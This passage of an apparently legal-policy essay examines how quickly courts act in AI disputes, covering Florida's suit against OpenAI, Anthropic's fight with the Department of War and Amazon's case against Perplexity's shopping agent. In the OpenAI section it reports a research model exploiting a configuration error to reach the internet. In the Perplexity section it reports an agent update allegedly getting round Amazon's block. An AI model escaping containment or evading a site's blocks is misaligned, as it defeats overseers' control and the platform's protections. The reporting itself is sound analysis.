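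OpenAI is likely to answer Florida with an argument it made in an earlier case. In October 2025, a man in Hawaii sought a federal court order barring the company from operating there. OpenAI replied that alleging potential future harm did not amount to an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Florida can point to more, including the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. But Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A judge would have to decide whether many small failures make a catastrophe likely enough to justify an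 order now, which is much harder than deciding whether a plane is about to leave.

Florida's delay could also matter, although a Florida judge doesn't have to follow Frank. The state waited 119 days after suing before it asked for the injunction. It has a good excuse for the part of the request about new models, because OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion only in July, and Christiano made his remarks in September. Its excuse is weaker for the parts about children and advertising, which were already central to the June complaint. The dispute over jurisdiction explains some of the wait, but Florida could have asked the state court for an injunction the day it sued.

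### Ten weeks without a reported ruling

The coverage up to early December does not mention a hearing on Florida's request either, but a state trial court can hold a short hearing or postpone a request without any reporter noticing.

The judge may not be to blame for the delay. Walker and Lotz's article carries a correction saying that Florida asked for a temporary injunction, not an emergency one. A Florida judge may also leave the applicant to arrange a hearing. When Florida's Sixth Judicial Circuit Court received an emergency request on June 5, 2026, in a lawsuit against Governor Ron DeSantis, it refused to consider the request without a hearing. Its *Order on the Verified Emergency Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2026) told the applicant to schedule one and notify everyone involved. If Uthmeier's office never pressed for a date, it cannot fairly blame the court for the wait.

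A state court can move faster against OpenAI when an applicant treats the matter as urgent. A woman suing as Jane Doe applied for a TRO on Friday, April 10, 2026, one day after filing her complaint in San Francisco. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (Doe, 2026) lists a hearing for the following Monday at 11 a.m. One person's application is easier to schedule than a request to halt a large company's research, but complexity alone does not explain the difference between three days and ten weeks.

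The detainees in Texas persuaded the Supreme Court to treat a judge's silence as a refusal. Florida would struggle to do the same without showing that it had told the court when the harm would become irreversible. Most of its requests involve no such moment, though for the request about new models the obvious candidate was the day OpenAI resumed training.

### OpenAI's own pause

OpenAI had already stopped some of the work for its own reasons when Florida filed its request. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 20, eight days before Florida went to court, and resumed on October 1, three days after the filing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*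 describes the stronger containment the company built.

Since the summer, the company had made it easier to stop a training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This interim default favors stopping, whereas a court usually leaves the activity alone until the applicant proves a need for the order.

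OpenAI's procedure led to a pause an hour after detection, faster than any court in the cases so far could act with both sides present. But the procedure only works on problems that OpenAI's monitors detect, and OpenAI decides when the danger has passed. Florida wanted someone outside the company to approve the safeguards before development continued, but OpenAI resumed on its own judgment.

A voluntary pause can also weaken the case for a court order just when the order would be most useful. On September 28, a judge could reasonably have seen no hurry to stop training that was already paused, but by October 1 that reason for waiting was gone. US courts generally don't drop a case merely because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct, since it could start again, but this principle doesn't speed up a ruling.

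Florida might not have known that training had resumed. OpenAI published its post about the new safeguards on October 23, which was 22 days after the restart. If that post was the first public notice of the restart, the discovery time was more than three weeks, twice as long as the pause.

An agreement could have solved this. Before seeking an injunction, Florida could have asked OpenAI to promise a week's notice before it resumed. OpenAI would have given up very little, and the court could have used the week to hold a hearing. Frank tried to get a similar agreement in Minnesota, and in J.G.G. the detainees' lawyers asked the government for one. Both attempts failed, so judges may need the power to require notice when the parties won't agree to it. An order to give notice would be far easier to justify than an order to halt research, because it would do almost no harm if the applicant was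 wrong.

### What stays in force without an order

An applicant can fail to get an order because the judge thinks it will lose the case, because it waited too long, or because nobody has ruled. Florida had already been refused an order for the first reason in August 2025, when a federal judge denied Uthmeier's request for an injunction against Snapchat because the state law behind it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

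| Outcome | Case | What the judge said about who is right | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on the merits | Florida's request against Snapchat | Florida will probably lose | Children can keep using Snapchat |
| Refusal for delay | xAI v. Ellison | Nothing | Minnesota's ban and its penalties |
| No reported ruling | Florida v. OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI's freedom to develop models |

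In both cases the existing situation continued. The refusal in Minnesota left an AI feature banned, while the lack of a ruling in Florida allowed AI development to go on. A party that already has the law on its side, or has physical control, can therefore win without persuading a judge.

The reason for a refusal matters for any AI agent that is supposed to follow the courts. Suppose a judge refuses the regulator's request to stop the bank's migration. If he refuses because the regulator has no power over the bank, the agent has good reason to follow the bank and finish. But if he refuses because the regulator took 20 hours to file, he has not decided who has authority, and the regulator may still win later. The agent could reasonably carry on copying accounts, but it should keep the old records until someone decides who has authority. An agent that recorded only "request denied" would delete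 the records in both cases.

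## A developer against a government: Anthropic v. Department of War

xAI and Florida each asked one court for an emergency order and did not get it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked two courts to suspend a government ban on its AI model, Claude. A judge in California suspended most of the ban 17 days later, but three judges in Washington refused to suspend the rest. The ban grew out of a disagreement over who decides what Claude may do for the military. That makes it the nearest real case to a developer and a state giving incompatible directions about a model's limits.

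### What each side wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and launch the strike itself. That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

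Anthropic argued mainly from what Claude could do reliably. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case. He wrote that testing had not shown Claude to be safe for autonomous weapons or surveillance. He warned that a mistake by an autonomous weapon could be grave, and that surveillance with AI could collect more about Americans than the user intended, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

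The department based its case on authority. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made a similar argument in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), saying that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the department. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even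 if it never intends sabotage.

Testing could settle much of the argument about reliability. Whether surveillance law is out of date is a policy question, which an elected government has a better claim to decide than a company does. But the government's right to decide what the military may lawfully do does not obviously include a right to make a particular company help.

According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for exceptions in individual cases. A phone call would be faster than any court, but Michael said this would give Anthropic an "approval role" in military operations. The department objected to needing the company's permission at all, so a faster answer would not have helped.

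Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats would have had opposite effects, since the first would have removed Claude from the military and the second would have kept it there.

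### One ban under two laws

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. But he also said that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

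Formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. The department relied on two statutes that sound alike:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The department's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology more broadly |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

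Because no single court could review both, Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in San Francisco against more than a dozen agencies and the other in Washington.

### Seventeen days in California

Anthropic asked Judge Lin for a TRO on the day it sued. The government at first had two days to respond, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. At 3 p.m. the next day, Lin held a 21-minute video conference. She replaced the two-day deadline with a preliminary injunction schedule, and the ban stayed in force in the meantime. The government would respond by March 17, Anthropic would reply by March 20, and both would argue on March 24.

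Lin granted the injunction on March 26, two days after the hearing, 17 days after the suit and 27 days after the designation. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she reasoned that a department worried about its chain of command could just stop using Claude, but that these measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic. She called that "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

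The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive and the department from applying Hegseth's announcement or the designation under section 3252. Lin required Anthropic to post only $100 as security. She did not order the department to use Claude, and she left it free to switch to another supplier by lawful means.

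Lin then put her order on hold for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to suspend it for longer. Judges do this to spare the parties from making changes they may soon have to undo. Without the hold, agencies might have reinstalled Claude on Friday and removed it again on Monday. But the hold also left the ban, which she thought was probably unconstitutional, in force for another week. The government appealed on April 2, the seventh day, and never asked for an emergency stay.

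The hold therefore achieved nothing in this case, although Lin could not have known that in advance. A shorter hold might have worked just as well. She could have let the injunction take effect after 48 hours unless the government had asked the Ninth Circuit for a stay by then. Even 48 hours would be too long in a case like the bank's.

### Four weeks in Washington

Anthropic filed its emergency motion in the D.C. Circuit at 11:15 p.m. on March 11, two days after its petition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the court set a timetable about 34 hours later and received the last brief on March 23. The judges denied the stay on April 8, 28 days after the motion and 40 days after the designation.

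In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit judges refused to grant a stay because they thought it would do more harm than waiting would. They did not decide who was right, and wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which they had found little precedent. But they accepted that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case and scheduled oral argument for May 19.

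### Why the courts disagreed

Both courts used versions of the four-part test for emergency relief, but they started with different parts of it. Lin considered the law first and found that Anthropic would probably win. Section 3252 required the government to show a risk of sabotage by an adversary, which is hard to show about an American company that the department itself had granted a Top Secret facility clearance. The D.C. Circuit postponed the legal questions and compared harms, which is closer to Bray's approach of giving more weight to harm than to predicting the winner.

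The courts also described Anthropic's harm differently. Lin treated the ban as punishment for speech, and courts regard the loss of constitutional rights as irreparable. The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic's interests were "primarily financial", because the company had not shown that it was speaking less during the case. The judges cited evidence that the dispute had been good publicity, including Amodei's remark to staff that Anthropic was second in the App Store. They still counted the lost money as irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover it from the government even if it won.

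The courts differed most over military need. The United States was in an armed conflict at the time, and the D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor". It thought Anthropic's financial harm mattered little compared with judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. Lin had avoided much of this problem by letting the department stop using Claude whenever it liked, as long as it did so lawfully. The D.C. Circuit might have granted a stay with the same exception, but some of its concerns would have remained because contractors could still have used Claude in their work for the department.

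The judges may explain some of the difference. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts Lin's 43-page ruling with the D.C. Circuit's four-page one, and notes that Trump appointed two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel. But the third, Karen Henderson, recorded no dissent in April, then dissented in September from the final decision against Anthropic, which suggests that a judge can think an applicant should win and still deny it interim relief.

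### What stayed in force

Once the D.C. Circuit had ruled, whether someone could use Claude depended on who they were and whom they were working for:

| User | Position after April 8 |
|---|---|
| A civilian agency, such as the Treasury | Free to use Claude |
| A defense contractor working for other customers | Free to use Claude |
| A defense contractor working for the department | Could not use Anthropic as a subcontractor |
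| The department itself | Free to continue removing Claude and refusing Anthropic's business under section 4713 |

The department could obey both rulings by setting aside its designation under section 3252 and acting on section 4713 instead, so the two did not strictly contradict each other. In practice, though, a judge had forbidden the department to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one law, while other judges allowed it to do so under another.

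This could easily mislead an AI agent told to follow the courts. An agent that found only Lin's injunction would conclude that the ban was suspended, and might resume work for the department that section 4713 still prohibited. The safer rule is to treat a ban as binding until a court has suspended every legal basis for it. If the bank's regulator issued its order to stop under two statutes, the bank would need to defeat the order under both before the agent could continue.

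### What agencies did while the courts deliberated

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude before a judge had ruled. On the day of the president's directive, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access "[e]ffective immediately". State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. Within a week, the Treasury had removed it, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it, and the nuclear weapons agency had ordered work that used it to stop.

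The department moved much more slowly, though its memo had called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat. On March 5, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Lin saw this contradiction as evidence that the department did not fear sabotage. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a military that relies on a tool during a conflict may have no safe way to drop it at once. But the 180-day period makes it harder to argue that the department had no time to hear Anthropic's side first.

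Negotiations also continued after the designation. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, Anthropic offered government agencies its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying it. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

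It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's existing contracts. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic. In the California case that summer, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The two statements may refer to different contracts.

Private companies also reacted before any court did. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the ban, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A later injunction cannot easily undo such decisions, because a customer that has spent weeks moving to another model has little reason to move back, especially while appeals could revive the ban.

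Neither court changed what Claude could do. Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout, so the limits it had already chosen for the model remained the default in the interim. But for the department, those restrictions were only contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude therefore did not have to choose between its developer and the state the way the bank's agent would have to choose between its orders.

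### The final rulings, and the appeals still open

Lin heard arguments on summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, in late July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the hearing to July 27, but Parloff (2026), in the live account *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, dates it to July 30. On August 27, she decided nearly everything in Anthropic's favor. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a hearing before the ban, and had misused section 3252. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covered final orders by eight other agencies but left the Pentagon free to end the relationship lawfully. Five agencies that had taken only interim steps won on that last claim.

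The government again asked for a seven-day hold. Lin refused this time, because the government had obeyed the preliminary injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in a case also called *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had ample support for excluding Claude under section 4713, and that it had done so because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. He wrote that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object.

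The different statutes could explain most of the disagreement in April, but not by September, because the two courts had by then reached different conclusions about the government's motive and about whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing. They also interpreted Claude's refusals of government requests differently. The D.C. Circuit observed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined an incident the government relied on heavily, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

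The courts also emphasized different kinds of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access a model already running on the department's systems, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains its values and restrictions into Claude before delivery. Both are true, and the second matters more for future models than for the one in use. By then the government worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a new version. Lin answered that the department tests each model and decides when to install it. That is a good answer if the tests can detect a hidden change, but the government disputed that they can, in general terms and without evidence.

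On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction was also still open in October. Until a higher court settles the matter, the legal position remains roughly as the table above shows, except that Lin's part of it now rests on a final judgment.

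Even that decision may not settle who controls a model's limits. Anthropic asked the courts whether the government could exclude and punish it for keeping the restrictions. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has had to decide whether the government could force a developer to remove such restrictions.

### Whether the courts were fast

Lin was quick by the standards of litigation. She took 17 days to rule on a ban that affected the whole federal government, and she received about a dozen briefs from outside groups. Judge Frank took 37 days to decide xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

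The time improved her decision. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no technical way to reach a deployed model. By March 24, Michael had dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates in his next statement. A judge who ruled on the government's first account alone, as in an ex parte hearing, would have relied on a claim that the government dropped a week later.

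Seventeen days was a long time for people who used Claude every day. Critics of slow courts, such as the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, could point out that some agencies cut off access within hours and that the ban stayed in force for 34 days, counting the hold. The bank's agent would have finished its migration 16 days before Lin ruled.

The wait mattered less for the department's own use of Claude, because the phase-out allowed six months and an injunction after 34 days left most of that time. But the D.C. Circuit's final ruling came 200 days after the petition and 24 days after September 1, the end of the 180 days the department had allowed for removing Claude. If the department kept to its timetable, a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude in place.

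Much of the delay in California came from the parties' own work:

| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 to March 9 | 10 | Anthropic negotiated until March 4 and prepared its suits |
| March 9 to 10 | 1 | Lin arranged the first conference |
| March 10 to 17 | 7 | The government wrote its response |
| March 17 to 20 | 3 | Anthropic wrote its reply |
| March 20 to 24 | 4 | Lin had the papers before the hearing |
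| March 24 to 26 | 2 | Lin wrote her ruling |
| March 26 to April 2 | 7 | The injunction was on hold |

The parties used 20 of the 34 days, and Lin needed only seven to prepare, hear the case and rule. Some of the parties' time was also her decision, because she gave the government a week to respond instead of two days. Discovery time was zero because the government used social media to announce the ban. Anthropic's ten days of filing time are easy to excuse because it did not have formal notice until the fifth day and was still trying to reach a deal.

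In Washington, the judges caused more of the wait. The court refused the emergency motion 28 days after it was filed. The parties spent ten of those days writing, and the court took the other 18. After the May argument, the court asked for more briefs, and both sides requested an extra week. In June, at Anthropic's request, the court combined the case with a second petition, and the briefing continued until August 3. The long wait in the Ninth Circuit was also partly voluntary. The government asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and Lin describes this as a mutual request.

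The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Yet at the March hearing its lawyer would not agree to an order against that part of the ban, and said only that the department "will take action as needed". If the government had conceded this on March 10, Lin could have suspended the contractor ban during the 21-minute conference, 23 days before her injunction took effect. A judge who needs weeks to rule on a whole ban could start by asking the government which parts it is prepared to defend, and suspend the others that day.

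## A user's instruction against a platform's: Amazon v. Perplexity

For months, Perplexity's shopping agent faced what amounted to two opposite orders for the same task, which Claude never did in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Perplexity's users told the agent to shop in their Amazon accounts, and Amazon told Perplexity to keep it out. In March 2026 a federal judge issued an order in Amazon's favor. An appeals court put the order on hold a week later and threw it out in August.

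### What the agent did

Perplexity, an AI startup, launched a web browser called Comet in July 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a toaster under $100 with slots wide enough for bagels. The agent can compare models, check reviews on other sites and buy the best one.

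The browser runs on the user's computer. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the court later decided the appeal on that basis.

Amazon claimed authority over Comet's agent because it owned the site where the agent was working. It had neither built nor deployed Comet, and it isn't a government. Amazon also couldn't instruct the agent directly, because it had no way to recognize it. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. According to Amazon, Comet sent the same string as Chrome, so the agent looked like a human customer. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, but a distinct string would also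 have let Amazon block it, which gave Perplexity a reason to refuse.

### Amazon's demands before the suit

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), traces the dispute to November 2024. At the time, Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. By Kaba's account, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

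In early August 2025, soon after Amazon first noticed Comet's agent in the store, it asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Kaba writes, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the string for this purpose. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on September 12 and 29. On October 31, Kaba sent the formal letter, which gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. Pacific time on November 3 to promise to comply. Amazon sued the next day.

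Amazon therefore took about four weeks from Comet's launch to discover the agent's activity, and about three more months to file suit. Judge Frank might have criticized a delay like that, as he did xAI's. But Amazon's repeated demands also strengthened its case, because the main precedent depended on whether the platform had clearly told the other company to stop.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

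Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A private company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Comet's users had authorized the agent to enter their accounts, but Amazon argued that only it could authorize anyone to enter its computers.

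The precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. With users' permission, it sent promotional messages through Facebook, and continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this precedent to AI agents before.

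On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win, though she had said at the hearing that the question was close. She cited strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also thought the harm would be irreparable because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it.

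Her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, but left Comet free to go anywhere else on the web. It also required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had already collected there. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that Perplexity had asked the judge to make Amazon post $1 billion as security, based on investors' valuation of the company, but she required no security.

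Perplexity publicly defended its users' rights, claiming that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", as CX Dive quotes it. If a person may send an assistant to buy a toaster, the argument goes, the shop should not be able to insist that she come herself. Perplexity also said Amazon had a commercial motive, because an agent doesn't look at the advertisements it sells.

Amazon replied that, to protect customers from fraud, it has to know when software is moving through their accounts. In the letter, Kaba cites security researchers who had tricked Comet into giving away private data, and also complains that the agent may miss the best price or not offer customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

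Both sides have a reasonable claim over part of what the agent does. The user should decide what to buy and who does the buying, while Amazon needs a way to protect its computers from a badly made agent. But Chesney's approach lets a platform exclude any agent for any reason, even an agent that serves customers better than the platform's own. McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about access to online data, complains that Chesney made no effort in her opinion to consider whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant. Perplexity's approach also has a problem, because Amazon can't screen out dangerous agents if agents don't have to identify themselves.

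### The appeals court decides a narrower question

Perplexity appealed the injunction the day after it was issued. On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated it without deciding whether the user's permission was enough. They held that Amazon would probably fail at an earlier step, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool.

Smith reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that this word covers people and companies but not software, so the agent could not have broken it. Perplexity is a company, but it only received screenshots and sent back instructions, which the court did not count as accessing Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. Because the law is mainly criminal, the judges also resolved any doubt in Perplexity's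 favor. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

They were not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm either. The complaint about a worse shopping experience was too abstract, and only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

The opinion leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the site itself. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A court might therefore rule differently if an agent did the same shopping from its developer's servers, even though the user and the platform would want the same things as before.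 Where an agent runs is a strange basis for deciding who has authority over it, but the judges were interpreting a law that Congress first passed in 1984.

The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to let the agent in. The court notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. An agent in this position should probably warn its user that Amazon objects, since she may face a claim if she ignores the objection.

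### The clock

The Ninth Circuit's opinion sets out the sequence of events. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) confirms the date of the complaint, PPC Land gives the date of the hearing, and FindLaw gives the date of the rehearing request. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports the court's answer.

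| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | Amazon sues and asks for a preliminary injunction | 0 |
| March 6, 2026 | Chesney holds a hearing | 122 |
| March 9 | She grants the injunction but holds it for seven days | 125 |
| March 10 | Perplexity appeals | 126 |
| March 16 | The Ninth Circuit grants an administrative stay | 132 |
| June 11 | The Ninth Circuit hears argument | 219 |
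| August 4 | It vacates the injunction | 273 |
| August 18 | Amazon asks the full court to rehear the case | 287 |
| September 10 | The court leaves the August ruling in place | 310 |

Chesney took 125 days to rule, compared with Lin's 17 in Anthropic's case, and Perplexity's agent could keep shopping in the meantime. Perplexity caused some of the delay. Law360 lists a motion by Perplexity to postpone the hearing and an order postponing it.

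The administrative stay came much faster. Chesney's hold was due to expire and let the ban take effect on Tuesday, March 17. MLex's *Perplexity AI wins temporary stay of US court order* (2026) is time-stamped the equivalent of 12:35 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco, so the two judges who granted the stay had less than half a day left. They ruled within six days of the appeal, and perhaps within three or four, since MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* dates the emergency request to late the previous week. The Ninth Circuit later replaced this brief stay with one that lasted until it decided the appeal.

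### What an agent that follows the courts would have done

Suppose that Comet's agent had a rule to obey the latest court ruling. What it did would have depended on whether it looked at who won or at whether the order was in force:

| Period | Latest ruling | Length | Agent that looks at who won | Agent that checks what is in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From November 4 | None | 125 days | Shops | Shops |
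| From March 9 | Injunction, on hold | 7 days | Stops | Shops |
| From March 16 | Injunction stayed | 141 days | Shops | Shops |
| From August 4 | Injunction vacated | 37 days, up to September 10 | Shops | Shops |

The first agent would have stopped on March 9 and started again a week later. The second would have kept going, because the injunction never took effect. The instruction in force for the agent did not change in ten months, although the courts ruled first for Amazon and then for Perplexity.

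An agent could easily make the first mistake, because the headline of PPC Land's March 9 report says the court "blocks" Comet from Amazon's accounts, and the seven-day hold appears only in the text. The March 16 reports could mislead an agent in another way. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) says the ban would stay on hold while the court considered the appeal. But the order, quoted in Digital Commerce 360 (2026), lasted only until the court ruled on Perplexity's request for a longer stay. If the judges had refused that request a week later, the ban would have taken effect, and an agent relying on the news report would have kept shopping in violation of it. An agent would be safer working from the orders themselves and recording when each one starts and what would end it.

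For the 310 days from the complaint to September 10, no court order barred the agent from Amazon or required it to enter. Even a careful agent with a rule to obey the courts therefore had to rely on its interim default. Perplexity had chosen that default before the suit began, and the default favored Perplexity's users. Amazon's instruction to stay out never changed, but nobody enforced it.

The default did little damage in this case. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and a shopper who receives the wrong item can usually return it. If the task had been irreversible, those ten months would have settled the dispute in the user's favor.

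### Fast appeals and repeated reversals

The two short delays helped Perplexity more than the final ruling did. If Chesney had not paused her own order, the agent would have had to stop on March 9 and could have resumed on March 16. If the Ninth Circuit had then refused a stay, the ban would have lasted 140 days, from March 17 until the court ruled on August 4 that Amazon had not been entitled to it. Perplexity would have had no security from which to recover its lost business.

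The Ninth Circuit moved quickly for an appeals court. It expedited the schedule, and Perplexity filed its opening brief on April 1, according to Mealey's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Amazon answered on April 22. Correcting the order still took 148 days. Only the administrative stay came within a week, and it did not decide who was right. If Amazon had won the appeal, the stays would have allowed nearly five months of unlawful shopping.

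The harm from a quick reversal depends on how long the agent's task takes. Buying a toaster takes minutes, so almost every purchase would start and finish under the same order, and Perplexity could switch the agent's access to Amazon off and on again with little disruption. The bank's migration takes 24 hours. If one court stopped that agent in the morning and another restarted it in the afternoon, both changes would harm the bank's customers. Before suspending an order for a few days, an appeals court should ask how another reversal would affect a half-finished task.

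If Perplexity had complied on March 9 with the requirement to destroy data, neither the stay a week later nor the ruling in August could have restored the data. Chesney's hold prevented this, but it also delayed the ban on access, even though Perplexity could have restored access immediately if the ban were lifted. She could have let the ban take effect at once and ordered Perplexity to preserve the data, without using it, until the appeal was over. Amazon would then have had most of the protection it asked for from the first day, and a higher court could still have reversed all of it.

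## After the order: Capconvert v. Brown and the agent that kept running

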